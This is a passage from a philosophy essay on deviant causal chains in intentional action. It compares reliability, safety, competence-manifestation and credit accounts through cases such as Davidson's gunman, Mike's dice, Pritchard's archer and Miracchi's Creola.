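Mele and Moser's example for the third condition is Ann, who hands out admission slips at a concert hall, red for women and blue for men. She keeps the blue slips in her left pocket and doesn't look at them. When Harry arrives, she reaches into that pocket and unknowingly gives him a piece of white litmus paper, which turns blue when a human hand touches it. Ann is wearing gloves, so it turns blue only when Harry takes it. Harry gets a blue slip, as Ann intended, but only by coincidence. They attribute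 the coincidence to the difference between what happened and what Ann's evidence led her to expect.

The third condition also has to exclude the gunman, because a good marksman seems to meet the other three. He killed the man, he followed his plan in firing, and his skill made firing a good rifle at that range a reliable means. But his evidence pointed to a death by bullet, and he had no skill at killing people by stampede.

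This is the expected verdict, but it depends on our judgment about what counts as a large departure and as the "way" he did it. As with knowledge of means, we have to describe the "way" finely enough to exclude the pigs, but not so finely that we also exclude the punctured lung in Robinson's example. The word "suitably", which occurs five times in Mele and Moser's analysis, leaves many such questions open.

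Shepherd drops the requirement about evidence. On this view, misleading evidence matters only because it tends to produce bad plans, which succeed less often. But misleading evidence sometimes produces a good plan. For example, Harriet, a high jumper, always sees the bar as higher than it is, so she jumps harder and clears it more reliably than she would if she saw it correctly.

Ann's case fits this proposal less neatly. Litmus paper of this kind turns blue in every bare hand, so once Ann had that slip, giving it to Harry was bound to work. To call her success unreliable, we have to consider other things that might have ended up in her pocket, such as a bus ticket.

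### Shepherd's success rates

Shepherd begins with control, which an agent has when they can carry out the same plan repeatedly, even when conditions vary. Frankie, a hopeless baseball player, shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. His intention caused the home run, and the result was exactly what he intended. But he would usually have missed if the ball had come in an inch higher or a little faster, so he had very little control over the result.

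Shepherd measures control by how often the agent succeeds across a set of circumstances. We can also count partial successes. If Bill throws 100 darts at the bullseye, he might hit it 11 times but land within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times.

The causal theory requires the intention to cause the result "in the right way", and Shepherd uses success rates to say what this means. A plan causes an agent's behaviour non-deviantly, relative to a set of circumstances, if and only if:

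- (a) the behaviour matches the plan, or some part of it, to a degree that is fairly normal for the agent in those circumstances;
- (b) the causal pathway that produced the behaviour leads to that degree of success often enough when the agent takes it; and
- (c) the plan is among the causes of the behaviour.

Clause (a) excludes Frankie, who does not normally hit home runs. Clause (c) excludes people who get what they planned through events in which the plan played no part. Clause (b) deals with someone who normally succeeds but this time succeeds in a way that seldom works.

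If the gunman is a good marksman, he meets (a), since he usually kills the people he shoots at, and he meets (c), since his plan led him to fire. He fails (b), because a shot that misses someone near a herd of pigs seldom kills that person. Shepherd can therefore explain why pigs are a worse route to the victim's death than a punctured lung, which often kills. On his account, it also doesn't matter that a bomber has no idea how his remote control works, as long as it works often enough.

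The definition also applies to deviance inside the body. Erasmus Mayr imagines two men who intend to wiggle their ears and then do. One has the knack, though he can wiggle them in only one way. The other lacks it, and his intention produces the movement by a fluke. Mayr uses the pair to argue against theories that require an action to vary with the content of the intention, because neither man could have wiggled his ears differently. Shepherd replies that over more attempts, only the man with the knack would keep succeeding.

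Non-deviant causation is one part of Shepherd's account of intentional action. On that account, acting intentionally is roughly exercising enough control in carrying out a good plan. A plan is good if following it reliably leads to an action of the relevant kind.

### One miss in a thousand

Suppose the gunman's bullet kills in 80 per cent of his attempts, and pigs kill the victim after one miss in a thousand. His overall chance of success is 80.02 per cent (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.001). In 100,000 attempts, we would expect 80,000 deaths by bullet and 20,000 misses, 20 of which end in death by pig. Suppose also that a herd is close to the victim in 40 of the misses, and that all 20 deaths by pig occur in those 40.

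| What the gunman did | Attempts | Deaths | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fired at the victim | 100,000 | 80,020 | 80.02% |
| Fired and missed | 20,000 | 20 | 0.1% |
| Fired and missed with a herd close to the victim | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Fired, missed and sent the herd over the victim | 20 | 20 | 100% |

Every row truly describes the shot in Davidson's story. If intentional killing required only a reliable method, the gunman would have killed the victim intentionally under the description "fired at the victim" but not under "fired and missed". We can dismiss the bottom row because its description of the method includes the success, but it is harder to choose between the others.

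A theory that appeals to reliability has to specify which kind of process it means, because a single process belongs to several kinds that differ in how reliable they are. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. *No achievement beyond intention* (Navarro 2015) gives the example of a person's belief that there is a barn in a field, which comes from perception, from vision, and from vision in broad daylight.

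Shepherd says we should split a set of attempts if it contains causal pathways that differ in relevant ways. This counts against the top row, which mixes deaths by bullet with deaths by pig. To choose the range of circumstances, Shepherd tells us to start from the actual situation and include everything about it that affects the outcome. Tormund, for example, is anxious but well rested. His success would be unusual for someone so anxious and normal for someone so rested, so we have to consider both facts together. We then work out how the situation could have varied and how likely each variation was, much as a scientist builds a causal model. Shepherd calls the resulting range a comprehensive set of circumstances.

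This doesn't settle whether to use 0.1 per cent or 50 per cent. The gunman's route works half the time if we keep the herd close to the victim, where it really was, but almost never if we let the pigs wander. Half the time is far better than Bill's record with the bullseye. Shepherd says we must correctly judge what type of situation the agent was in, and admits that this can be difficult. Most of us would probably let the pigs wander, because we think of them as an accident of the setting. But thinking of them that way is close to the judgment the account was supposed to explain. On Shepherd's view, an odd route that worked every time in the agent's circumstances would not be deviant.

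### Mike's dice

Even if we could agree on how to measure reliability, it might not be enough. Mike will win $20 unless his next roll of two fair dice is a double six. He rolls them, hoping to win, and gets a seven. Only one of the 36 equally likely results would have lost him the money, so his chance of winning was 35/36, or about 97.2 per cent. (Shepherd puts it at about 92 per cent, which is too low.)

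Mele and Moser deny that Mike intentionally rolled something other than a double six. They call his success "statistically reliable luck". Their fourth condition requires control as well as good odds, and Mike has no control over which sides land face up.

Shepherd asks what control could be if it is not a high rate of success. The basketball player Nash makes 92 per cent of his free throws. Sometimes he can improve his chances by concentrating or taking a deep breath, but even when he has done all he can, he sometimes misses, and not every miss is his fault. Shepherd sees no obvious reason to treat this remaining chance differently from the chance in the dice, and concludes that reliability is the most we can require. He grants that this sounds wrong about Mike, but thinks we are misled by Mike's fixed odds and his inability to see or influence the dice, since most intentional actions have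 parts like that.

The two men still differ. Nash will miss more often if he stops concentrating, and if he decided to hit the rim instead, he probably could. Mike's odds stay the same however he rolls, and he would have got the same seven if he had been hoping for a double six. John Bishop's definition of control captures this difference by requiring that if the agent had intended something different, his behaviour would have differed to match.

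Other philosophers have proposed that an agent has control only if he can raise his odds of success. Joshua Gert objected that someone might set off a device that has a fixed 92 per cent chance of killing another person. If the victim dies, the person who set it off has plainly killed him intentionally, even though he couldn't change the odds. Similarly, someone who turns on a light using a faulty switch that works 92 per cent of the time does so intentionally.

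We might answer Gert that pressing the switch does raise the odds, since the light would have stayed off otherwise. But rolling the dice also raises Mike's odds of winning, from zero to 97.2 per cent. If we compare different ways of pressing and different ways of rolling, neither person can affect the odds. So on either comparison, the test gives the same result for the switch and the dice. Bishop's test has a similar problem, because someone who can only press a switch or leave it alone can carry out few other intentions with it.

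Gert suggests that someone who rolls dice doesn't plan for them to come up a certain way *because* she rolls them. Shepherd replies that she could, and that Mike does, since he rolls the dice to get a winning result. Another possible difference is that the switch turns on the light because of how someone wired it, whereas Mike wins only because nearly every result counts as a win. If that is why we think Mike was lucky, we care about both how often a method works and why it works.

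### Could he easily have failed?

Someone can use a method that usually works and still come close to failing on a particular occasion. A success is safe if the agent, acting in the same way, could not easily have failed. Shepherd takes two versions of safety for beliefs from Pavese, and we can apply both to successes. A belief is safe if it is true in all similar cases, and weakly safe if it is true in most, or sufficiently many, of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Duncan Pritchard's related definition of luck: a true belief is lucky if it would be false in most nearby possible worlds where the person forms it in the same way. A nearby possible world is a way things could have gone with only a small change.

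Reliability and safety can each occur without the other. A careful driver gets home by a route she has driven a thousand times, but a tree falls across the road just behind her. Her method was reliable, but her success was unsafe. A poor golfer sinks a putt on a green that slopes towards the hole from every side. Her putting is unreliable on greens in general, but this success was safe because she could hardly have missed.

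Requiring success in *all* similar cases is too strict. It excludes Mike, because a slightly different flick of the wrist might have produced a double six, but it also excludes Nash, who would have missed with a slightly different release. Requiring success in *most* similar cases includes Nash, but it also includes Mike.

Safety seems to give the wrong verdict on the gunman if he is an excellent shot and the gust was a freak. The pigs could easily have run the other way, but in most situations like his there is no gust, the bullet hits and the man dies. His success in bringing about the death is then weakly safe, even though pigs did the killing. He acts "in the same way" in those other situations in the sense that he aims and fires exactly as he did, and only the route from the shot to the death is different. If we count the route as part of his way of acting, his success becomes unsafe,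 but then we are choosing between descriptions again, as we had to with reliability.

### The one unprotected target

Pritchard uses an archer, Archie, to argue that an achievement need not be safe. Archie picks one of many targets at random and hits it with a skilful shot. Unknown to him, force fields protect all the other targets and would have repelled his arrow. He could easily have failed, but the hit seems to be his achievement, and he seems to have made it intentionally.

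Archie has environmental luck, meaning that he succeeds in the normal way but his surroundings could easily have made him fail. The gunman has intervening luck, meaning that luck affects how his performance leads to success. We can change the case so that the gunman has environmental luck instead. He picks one of ten guards at random and shoots him dead, not knowing that the other nine are wearing body armour. This success is unsafe, because he could easily have picked a guard in armour, but nobody would call the killing unintentional.

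Pritchard thinks the driver who looks at the one real barn among fakes is in Archie's position. The driver gets the truth through his own ability, but Pritchard denies that he has knowledge, because his belief could easily have been false. If Pritchard is right about both cases, intervening luck prevents both knowledge and intentional success, but environmental luck prevents only knowledge, so the parallel between the gunman and Gettier cases is limited.

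Navarro tries to preserve the link between knowledge and achievement by arguing that only intentional actions and their intended effects count as achievements. Archie intended to hit a target, and to hit the one he had picked, and he achieved both. He did not achieve hitting *the only target without a force field*, because he did not intend to. If he had tried, he would have been guessing, since he had no idea which one it was. Similarly, Navarro thinks the driver knows there is a barn in the field, but not that there is a barn in a field surrounded by fakes. The driver is also reliable at recognising barns in the world at large, where areas full of fakes are rare.

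Navarro also questions whether Archie's success is unsafe. J. Adam Carter had argued that in most nearby worlds Archie hits a protected target and fails. Navarro answers that in those worlds Archie has usually chosen a different target. If we hold his choice fixed, he nearly always succeeds. So whether his success is safe depends on whether shooting "in the same way" includes shooting at the same target.

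One objection to Navarro is that people achieve things they did not exactly intend. Usain Bolt ran 100 metres in 9.58 seconds in 2009, probably without aiming for exactly that time. Navarro replies that the figure is only a more exact description of what Bolt did intend, which was to run faster than anyone ever had. But "hitting the only unprotected target" also looks like a more exact description of hitting a target. A better reason for treating the two cases differently may be that Bolt's time reflected how well he ran, while the missing force field had nothing to do with how well Archie shot.

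Navarro's condition doesn't exclude the original gunman, since he intended to kill this man and the man died. Navarro does say that Archie hit his target in a "non-wayward" way, but this assumes the distinction between normal and deviant routes.

### Long shots

Skilled people sometimes attempt things they usually fail at. Suppose a sharpshooter hits a target two kilometres away about once in 25 shots. When she hits it, she seems to do so intentionally, although her method is unreliable and her success is unsafe.

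Shepherd discusses an agent with the same 4 per cent success rate. If the same kind of causal pathway produces the hits and the misses, Shepherd counts them all as non-deviant and accepts that the hits involve some luck. This verdict is reasonable but fits the definition poorly. A hit is not normal for the sharpshooter, and her pathway leads to one only 4 per cent of the time, so the definition would have to count 4 per cent as "often enough".

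If it does, suppose the gunman works in a district with so many nervous pigs that they trample his victim after one miss in 25. Missing would then work as often for him as shooting does for her, but only her success seems intentional.

Shepherd could point to the sharpshooter's near misses. Most of her bullets may land within a metre or two of the target, as most of Bill's darts land near the bullseye, so a hit is the best result in a pattern she reliably produces. The trampling isn't part of such a pattern, and would have been just as likely if the gunman had aimed worse. This seems to be the right contrast, but it is about how the result depends on the agent's aim rather than how often the result occurs.

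A reliability requirement therefore rules out Frankie's home run, and it rules out the pigs case if we describe the gunman's method as missing. But it allows Mike's success, and it rules out the sharpshooter's unless we set the threshold so low that it also allows some cases like the pigs case. A safety requirement rules out successes that nearly went wrong, but Archie's is one of them. It also fails to rule out the gunman's success if his bullet would have killed the man but for a freak gust.

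## Does success count when it manifests competence?

A sharpshooter's rare hits on a distant target seem to come from her skill, whereas deaths by stampede don't seem to come from the gunman's skill, even if they follow his misses just as often. The philosopher Ernest Sosa built a theory of intentional action on this difference.

### Accurate, adroit and apt

Sosa's *Judgment & Agency* (2015) presents the theory as part of an account of knowledge and judgment. Neta's review, *Judgment and Agency* (2015), sets out its terms. A performance is accurate if it achieves its aim. It is adroit if the performer exercises a competence, which is a disposition to succeed reliably enough when one tries in suitable conditions. It is apt if its accuracy *manifests* that competence. An archer's shot is accurate if the arrow hits the target and adroit if she shoots well, but apt only if the hit manifests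 her skill.

In "Mind-World Relations", an essay from the same year, Sosa argues that intentional action, perception and knowledge are all apt performances. Hazlett (2015), in *The Normativity of Mind-World Relations*, illustrates this with pairs of cases. You might startle your boss intentionally, or by accidentally dropping your tray. You might see the sun, or have a similar visual experience because of a torch. Smith's belief about the ten coins fits the same pattern. It is accurate because it is true, and adroit because he reasoned well from good evidence. But it is true because of coins he never counted, so its truth does not manifest his skill at reasoning.

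### Two gusts of wind

An expert archer aims well and releases cleanly. A gust blows her arrow off course, a second gust blows it back, and it hits the target. Her competence helped cause the hit, because if she had released the arrow at a different angle or speed, the same gusts would have carried it somewhere else. As Shepherd explains, Sosa accepts this but denies that the shot is apt, because it needed a lucky gust to succeed.

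We can ask the same questions about the gunman and some of the other people discussed so far.

| | Succeeds | Performs competently | Competence helps to cause the success | Success manifests competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archer in still air | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Archer with two gusts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good marksman whose victim dies under pigs | Yes | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Robinson's shooter, if he is a good shot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
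| Frankie, who swings with his eyes shut | Yes | No | No | No |

The gunman is an easier case for Sosa than the archer. The archer's arrow would have missed if she had aimed differently, but a badly aimed shot would have frightened the pigs just as much. Sosa's older theory (2007) can therefore explain why the killing was not intentional. On that theory, a performance is apt if it succeeds *because* it is competent, and a competence can explain why something exists without explaining what it is like. In *Manifest Failure*, Turri (2011) gives the example of a carpenter whose skill explains why a house exists but not why it now stands abandoned. Similarly, the gunman's marksmanship explains why he took a well-aimed shot but not why the man died.

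The older theory fails when competence explains the success, but in a strange way. In one of Turri's examples, Sherlock Holmes watches Dr Watson inspect a murder scene. Holmes knows that Dr Hubble is the murderer, and sees that Watson's competent but not masterly inspection will lead him to conclude, wrongly, that the murderer has a limp. Holmes doesn't want such careful work to end in failure, so he kicks Hubble hard enough to give him a permanent limp. Watson's belief is now true because he was competent, but he doesn't know that the murderer has a limp.

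In a similar example from Ward, an angel sees a gust ruin a skilful shot, pities the archer and blows the arrow back on course. According to Ward, cases like this led Sosa to replace "because of competence" with "manifests competence". The archer with two gusts shows that a success can depend on competence without manifesting it even when nobody interferes. Without that case, we might blame the oddity of the others on Holmes's and the angel's choices to step in.

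### Skill, shape and situation

Sosa divides a complete competence into three layers, which he illustrates with driving. A good driver keeps her *skill* even when she is asleep. To drive well, she must also be in good *shape*, for instance awake and sober, and in a suitable *situation*, with a working car and passable roads.

These conditions could include almost anything. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, Sosa argues in a 2010 paper that which conditions count depends partly on when a society values good performance. We care how well people see when they are sober and alert and the light is good, so those are the conditions in which we judge their eyesight.

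This structure suggests a quick explanation of the gunman case, but it is inadequate. The gunman had the skill, and he was in good shape if his hands were steady, but perhaps the gust put him in a bad situation. He would then have lacked complete competence, so the death could not have manifested it. But people can show skill in bad conditions. Turri points out that Tiger Woods won golf's US Open with a damaged knee and a fractured leg, and his victory still manifested his skill. If the gunman's bullet had hit in spite of the gust, he would have killed the man intentionally. So the gust matters only because it made him miss, and we still have to explain why the death did not manifest his competence when the pigs caused it.

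Shepherd objects that Sosa treats skill as something separate from the agent's circumstances. Skill at driving is always skill in some circumstances, so we have to choose the circumstances before we can call anyone skilled. A marksman who has trained only in still air may be excellent on an indoor range and poor on a windy hillside. Unless we say which setting we mean, it isn't clear what competence a hit would have to manifest.

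We also have to decide how reliable a competence must be. *Succeeding Competently* (von Kriegstein 2019) reports that Sosa and others require less reliability for difficult tasks. A batter who gets a base hit about a third of the time may be competent at batting, but someone who gets to the ballpark on time only a third of the time is not competent at being punctual. If shooting at two kilometres is hard enough, the sharpshooter's rare hits can still manifest competence. Deaths by stampede don't manifest the gunman's marksmanship, however often they occur.

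Von Kriegstein thinks even a flexible threshold may be too demanding. Ricky is a baseball pitcher who has often failed under pressure and has a dreadful record against the batter he now faces. With the bases loaded, he throws three excellent curveballs and strikes the batter out. This seems to be his achievement, although he would usually have failed. In later work, Turri calls a success that manifests an unreliable ability a "mere attainment". Von Kriegstein replies that if Ricky's strikeout is as valuable as other achievements, reliability no longer matters, and Turri has to explain how an attainment differs from beginner's luck.

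A success can be apt, meaning that it manifests competence, without being safe, meaning that it could not easily have been a failure. Pritchard's archer could easily have picked a protected target, but his hit manifests his skill. Sosa treats the driver who sees the one real barn in the same way, and since 2007 he has denied that knowledge must be safe. Turri defends this verdict with the case of Bad Henry, who wants to destroy a barn and blows up the only real one in the area with a bazooka. Henry seems to have known that he was destroying a barn, which requires knowing that it was a barn. If so, environmental luck prevents neither knowledge nor intentional success, and the gunman and Gettier cases are more alike than Pritchard allows.

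### The glass and the ray

Sosa leaves manifestation undefined, pointing out that we already recognise it in ordinary objects. If a fragile glass falls and shatters on the floor, its shattering manifests its fragility. But suppose that just before it lands, someone zaps it with a ray powerful enough to shatter an iron dumbbell. The glass is fragile and it shatters, but its shattering doesn't manifest its fragility.

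In this version, the glass's fragility seems irrelevant. Hazlett describes a zapper who hates fragile things and so makes the glass shatter just as it hits the floor. In his case, the glass shatters when it does partly *because* it is fragile, just as Watson's belief is true because he is competent. But it still doesn't shatter in the way that makes us call glass fragile.

Turri gives an example that follows Zagzebski's recipe of bad luck cancelled by good luck but involves no mind. You put a cup of water in a microwave oven and press start. Normally the microwaves would boil the water, but this time they set fire to a badly insulated wire. The fire shuts off the part that produces the microwaves, then spreads to the compartment with the cup and boils the water. The boiling does not manifest the oven's power to boil water.

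A result can also fail to manifest a disposition because it is the wrong kind of result. Turri catches a falling carafe because he knows that glass is fragile. The carafe stays intact because of its fragility, but fragile things are not disposed to stay intact. The gunman's case is like the burning oven, not the carafe, because marksmanship can produce a death, but something else intervened before it did.

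### Is manifestation "the right way" under a new name?

Von Kriegstein thinks that "manifests competence" may only rename the causal theory's problem, replacing one mysterious phrase with another. Hazlett similarly worries that "in the right way" may mean only "in whatever way action is caused".

Sosa replies by comparing manifestation to politeness. People can tell polite behaviour from rude behaviour without being able to state a rule that covers every case, because they share conventions. Hazlett reports that for Sosa, similar conventions distinguish success that manifests competence from success that competence merely causes, by fixing what counts as normal. They belong to what Sosa calls the "commonsense that humans live by". We have good reason to have them, because whether a success manifests competence affects whom we trust, praise and blame.

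This reply partly succeeds. An explanation has to stop somewhere, and it is progress to show that the gunman, Smith, the glass and the oven all illustrate one relation, especially if we understand that relation well in the case of the glass. But conventions are an awkward basis for the relation. Whether it is rude to eat with your fingers depends on where you are, and it is hard to believe that whether a man killed someone intentionally does too. Sosa could say that convention settles only which relation the word "manifest" refers to, and that whether the relation holds in a given case doesn't depend on us, but we would still want to know what the relation is.

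Shepherd objects that intuitions about manifestation can mislead, particularly about odd routes to success that work every time. People's intuitions also differ, as they did about Fred and the squirrel, so shared convention may not settle cases like Fred's or the gunman's.

Ward tries to say what manifestation is instead of leaving it undefined. The proposal has three steps:

1. Identify the features that make the agent reliable. For an archer, these include her aim, her poise and her understanding of how arrows fly.
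2. Find the best explanation of how those features make her reliable. The explanation must cover all the circumstances in which she is reliable and be as informative as possible within that limit.
3. Check whether this particular success came about in the way described in that explanation.

The best explanation of an archer's reliability is roughly that she chooses a suitable angle and force and shoots accordingly, and that the arrow then follows the path she expects. Angels aren't part of this explanation, because she is reliable in many places where there are none. A shot that needed an angel therefore doesn't manifest her skill. Similarly, deduction reliably gives Smith true beliefs because it leads from truths to other truths, but this time he started from a falsehood.

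The proposal also distinguishes the pigs case from the punctured lung case. A marksman is good at killing people because his steady hands and good aim put bullets into their bodies, where the bullets damage organs they need. This explanation covers both the heart and the lung. An explanation limited to the heart would leave out many of his successes, while one limited to the fact that he fires and people die would tell us very little. Pigs cause so few of the deaths that they hardly help to explain why he is reliable.

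Ward's account still relies on judgment, because we have to balance how much an explanation covers against how informative it is. Ward also leaves open which circumstances to include, treating that question as the generality problem, separate from deviance. The account begins with a reliable disposition, so it doesn't apply directly to Ricky. But it gives a reason for the verdict on the gunman, whereas Sosa appeals to intuition.

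### Bradford's drivers and von Kriegstein's millionaires

Other philosophers have tried to distinguish achievements from lucky successes without using the idea of manifestation. Gwen Bradford proposes that an agent's competence depends on her justified true beliefs about how her actions lead to the result. As von Kriegstein presents the proposal, it amounts to a fraction:

*degree of competence = weighted total of the justified true beliefs she has about the activity ÷ weighted total of those she could have about its causal chains*

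A belief has more weight if it covers more of the causal chain. A driver's belief that pressing the pedal will speed up the car has more weight than her belief that moving her foot will press the pedal. The gunman would get a low score, because he was wrong about the bullet and knew nothing about the pigs.

Von Kriegstein argues that Bradford's account gives the wrong results for two drivers. Rudy drives well but thinks his car runs on AA batteries. Bradford holds that Rudy would be a more competent driver if he knew how the engine worked, but that knowledge would only make him a better mechanic. Ben knows everything about cars, driving and the route but has never been in a car, so he isn't a competent driver. An example that Shepherd uses against intellectualists raises the same problem for Bradford. Two sprinters, Dan and Dave, have the same beliefs about running, but Dan's calf muscles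 are more elastic, and only he can run 100 metres in under ten seconds.

Thomas Hurka proposes instead that an achiever must have a justified belief that she will succeed. Von Kriegstein replies with the example of Karl, an excellent philosopher who thinks little of his own abilities but completes a PhD anyway, which is plainly an achievement. A competent person is usually justified in expecting to succeed because she is competent, so her competence can't consist in that justified expectation.

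Von Kriegstein's own account has to deal with cases much like the gunman's. Oliver wants to be a millionaire by the age of 24 and starts a promising pornography business. A new government unexpectedly bans the industry. Oliver's rich uncle learns about the business and is so outraged that he has a fatal heart attack, and Oliver inherits enough to reach his goal. His business did make him rich, but not in a way that counts as his achievement.

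Von Kriegstein thinks success by an unlikely route can be fine, so the unlikeliness of Oliver's route wouldn't by itself explain what is wrong with his success. Lloyd, a trader, bets that a group of mortgages will fail, but also buys assets that will pay well if the group survives. To his surprise it survives, and he makes a profit by an unlikely route that he had planned for.

Rudy's mistake differs from Oliver's because correcting it would give him no reason to drive differently. If Oliver had foreseen the ban, he should have chosen another business. Von Kriegstein concludes that someone competently reaches a goal if and only if:

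- she reaches it, and she would also reach it in most nearby possible worlds with the same relevant initial conditions, including what she does in order to reach it or while aware that it makes success more likely; and
- she justifiably thinks her plan is good, and no unforeseen event would have removed this justification if she had foreseen it, unless some other actual event would have restored it if she had known about that too.

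The exception in the last line is for cases such as one in which a court immediately strikes down the ban and Oliver's business makes him rich. But it also seems to cover the gunman. If he is a good marksman, his victim dies in most nearby worlds. He justifiably thought his plan was good, and he would not have thought so if he had foreseen the gust. But if he had also known that his shot would drive the pigs over his victim, firing would have been an excellent plan. Oliver's inheritance could restore his justification in the same way.

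Von Kriegstein could reply that the further event must restore the original route, as the court does, rather than supply a new one. That would exclude the pigs, but it brings back the question of when two chains of events count as the same route.

### Credit and praise

On John Greco's account of success due to ability, as Turri and von Kriegstein describe it, an agent deserves credit for a success if her ability is a salient part of its causal explanation. Salience depends on our interests and on what is unusual. If someone asks why the gunman's victim died, we will naturally mention the pigs, not the gunman's aim.

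Von Kriegstein objects that whether something is an achievement can't depend on who is talking about it. Charlemagne's conquest of Saxony doesn't become an achievement when historians discuss it and stop being one when other people do. Whether a killing is intentional can't depend on who is talking about it either. Someone who works with nervous pigs every day might find the stampede unremarkable and the gunshot salient, but this would not make the killing intentional.

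If credit depends on salience, people who have help also get too little of it. If you set up a goal brilliantly and your teammate taps the puck into an empty net, your pass is the most salient part of the explanation, but your teammate still scores intentionally. Jennifer Lackey raises the corresponding problem about knowledge in *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know* (2007). In the version Turri retells, Morris arrives at a railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passerby knows the city extremely well and tells him that the tower is two blocks east. Morris now seems to know where it is, but the passerby deserves most of the credit for Morris's true belief.

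This is a problem for credit theories. If believers deserve credit even when their abilities are only slightly involved, Smith seems to deserve it too, because he reasoned carefully from his evidence. If their abilities must be much more involved, Morris doesn't deserve credit and so, on these theories, doesn't know where the tower is. Greco answers that people can share credit, and that Morris's abilities only need to be "appropriately involved". Turri points out that this phrase needs explaining and suggests that an ability is appropriately involved when the success manifests it.

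This suggestion helps with the hockey player, because putting the puck in the net manifests his skill, even if it took very little skill. It helps less with Morris. He can tell a sober adult from a drunk one and would probably notice an absurd answer, but Morris is right about the two blocks because the passerby knows Chicago. A defender of the suggestion has to say either that Morris's modest competence is enough or that the competence belongs partly to the passerby.

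Greco later proposed that an ability must contribute to a success in a way that would regularly serve our purposes. Ward replies that lightning has the power to kill, and that whether a death manifests this power doesn't depend on our purposes.

Part of the difficulty is that "credit" can mean praise or something weaker. Riggs (2009) says credit theories require only that being right is *attributable* to the knower, not that the knower deserves praise for it. Morris doesn't deserve praise for listening to directions, but his true belief may still be attributable to him. Riggs also doubts that Morris knows where the tower is if he accepts a stranger's word without thought.

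Sosa makes a similar point with a sharp knife. If it cuts cleanly because it is sharp, we can credit the cut to its sharpness, although the knife intended nothing and isn't morally responsible. So a success can manifest a disposition without anyone acting intentionally or deserving praise. If the gunman's bullet had hit, the death would have manifested his marksmanship, but the killing would have been no less wicked for that.

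Hazlett agrees that calling something an action doesn't praise it, and adds that an intentional success need not be worth anything. Someone who sets out to acquire a saucer of mud and skilfully gets one may do no good. Sosa thinks we benefit from distinguishing successes that manifest competence from those that competence merely causes. Hazlett replies that a distinction can be useful without either side being better, just as it is useful to tell hawks from handsaws.

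The knife example also shows that intentional action requires more than manifesting competence. Sosa's theory of action adds an intention, and he distinguishes people from hearts and other mechanisms by their ability to choose what they do. Neta observes that mechanisms can also perform accurately, adroitly and aptly, and finds nothing in *Judgment & Agency* that explains what choice adds. This doesn't affect the verdict on the gunman, who chose to shoot and intended to kill, but it means that Sosa's account of the link between competence and success is not yet a full account of agency.

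## If the strange route always works, is the success still a fluke?

Sosa asks whether a success manifests competence, while Shepherd asks how often the route to it works. They can agree about the gunman because his route to the death was strange and unreliable, but they disagree about systematic deviance, in which a strange route leads to success every time in the agent's circumstances.

### Two tricks that cancel out

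Creola's friend Fred goes away for a month and sends George news every day to pass on to her. As a joke, Fred tells George the opposite of what happened. George, playing a joke of his own, tells Creola the opposite of whatever Fred told him. Creola believes George, as she would believe any friend, and all month her beliefs about Fred's trip are true.

Lisa Miracchi published this case in 2015, with Sosa's theory of knowledge as a main target. Miracchi thinks Creola doesn't know what Fred has been doing. Yet Creola's competence at learning from what people tell her seems to explain why her beliefs are *true*, not only why she has them. As Shepherd quotes the case, if Creola had not relied on this competence, she would have noticed signs in George's voice and eyes that he was lying, rejected his reports, and been wrong about the trip.

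Shepherd gives a parallel case about action. Robin is a skilled archer who plays a game in which his friend John tells him where a target is and Robin hits it. This target is out of sight, so Robin has to curve his shot around a bend. He doesn't know that a strange wind beyond the bend will push the arrow off course, or that the arrow's tail will then graze a tree, which will put it back on course. This happens every time.

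Robin's shot resembles the one with two gusts of wind, which Sosa refused to call apt. Shepherd takes Sosa to deny, for the same reason, that Robin hits the target intentionally.

### Is Robin lucky?

Shepherd thinks Robin hits the target intentionally. Robin can't see or correct the arrow once it has passed the bend, but for Shepherd this matters no more than Mike's inability to influence his dice, as long as the process is reliable enough.

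Shepherd also suggests why people may think otherwise. In the story, the wind always behaves the same way, but we tend to imagine an ordinary wind, which could easily swirl differently. Similarly, we imagine that Fred could easily slip up and tell George the wrong thing. We are then judging an unreliable process instead of the one in the story.

Shepherd argues that if the odd route really works every time, it is just how things work there, and the success isn't lucky. If it doesn't, the storyteller has picked out a few successes from a wider range of circumstances in which the route often fails. The success is then lucky, but on Shepherd's account it also isn't intentional. Neither case is a counterexample to the account.

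An everyday example supports this. Suppose an electrician makes two mistakes in wiring a light switch, and the second cancels the first, so the switch works as its label says. Someone who presses "on" turns on the light intentionally. It would be strange to call their success a fluke, even though the wiring would surprise another electrician.

If Shepherd's explanation is right, the feeling that the success is a fluke should fade once we are convinced the route is dependable. It does seem to fade for Robin, but less so for Creola, perhaps because her friends' tricks are not very dependable. Either friend might get bored or confess. The tricks also cancel out only for yes-or-no questions. If Fred went swimming, he says he didn't, and George says Fred did. But if Fred lies about which of five museums he visited, George's lie will probably not name the right one.

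Shepherd's account is about intentional action, and he says only in passing that there may be lessons here for anyone comparing action with knowledge. Someone could agree that Robin hits the target intentionally but still deny that Creola knows about the trip. In that case, the parallel between deviance and Gettier cases would not hold when the strange route is dependable.

### Must the agent have learned that the route works?

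Bobby's bomb went off because a satellite responded to his signal, and his case suggests why knowledge and action might differ here. According to Gibbons, if this became the standard way of blowing people up, Bobby would know that the button would work, and he would set off the bomb intentionally. The device's good record would then be due to the satellite, so his evidence would be properly connected with what made his belief true.

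This involves more than reliability, because the route may have been reliable all along. The satellite was meant to intercept signals like Bobby's. If it always sends its warning on the same frequency, the warning would set off any bomb like his. On Shepherd's account, then, Bobby may have acted intentionally even in the original story. Gibbons thinks he didn't, because Bobby's evidence had nothing to do with the satellite.

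Gibbons doesn't require Bobby to find out about the satellite, since most of us make phone calls and stop cars without knowing how phones or brakes work. We might still ask whether an agent's confidence has to come from the route having worked before.

For knowledge, a track record seems to matter, at least when the agent is wrong about how the route works. Suppose a lamp shows whether a meeting room is occupied, and two mistakes in its wiring cancel out. On the first morning, a visitor trusts the lamp because an electrician has certified that the wiring is correct. Her belief that the room is occupied is true, but she seems to be in an ordinary Gettier case. After several years in which the lamp has never misled anyone, the people who use it do seem to know whether the room is occupied, even though nobody has discovered the mistakes. Creola is more like the visitor. She trusts George because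 friends usually tell the truth, not because she has checked his earlier reports about Fred.

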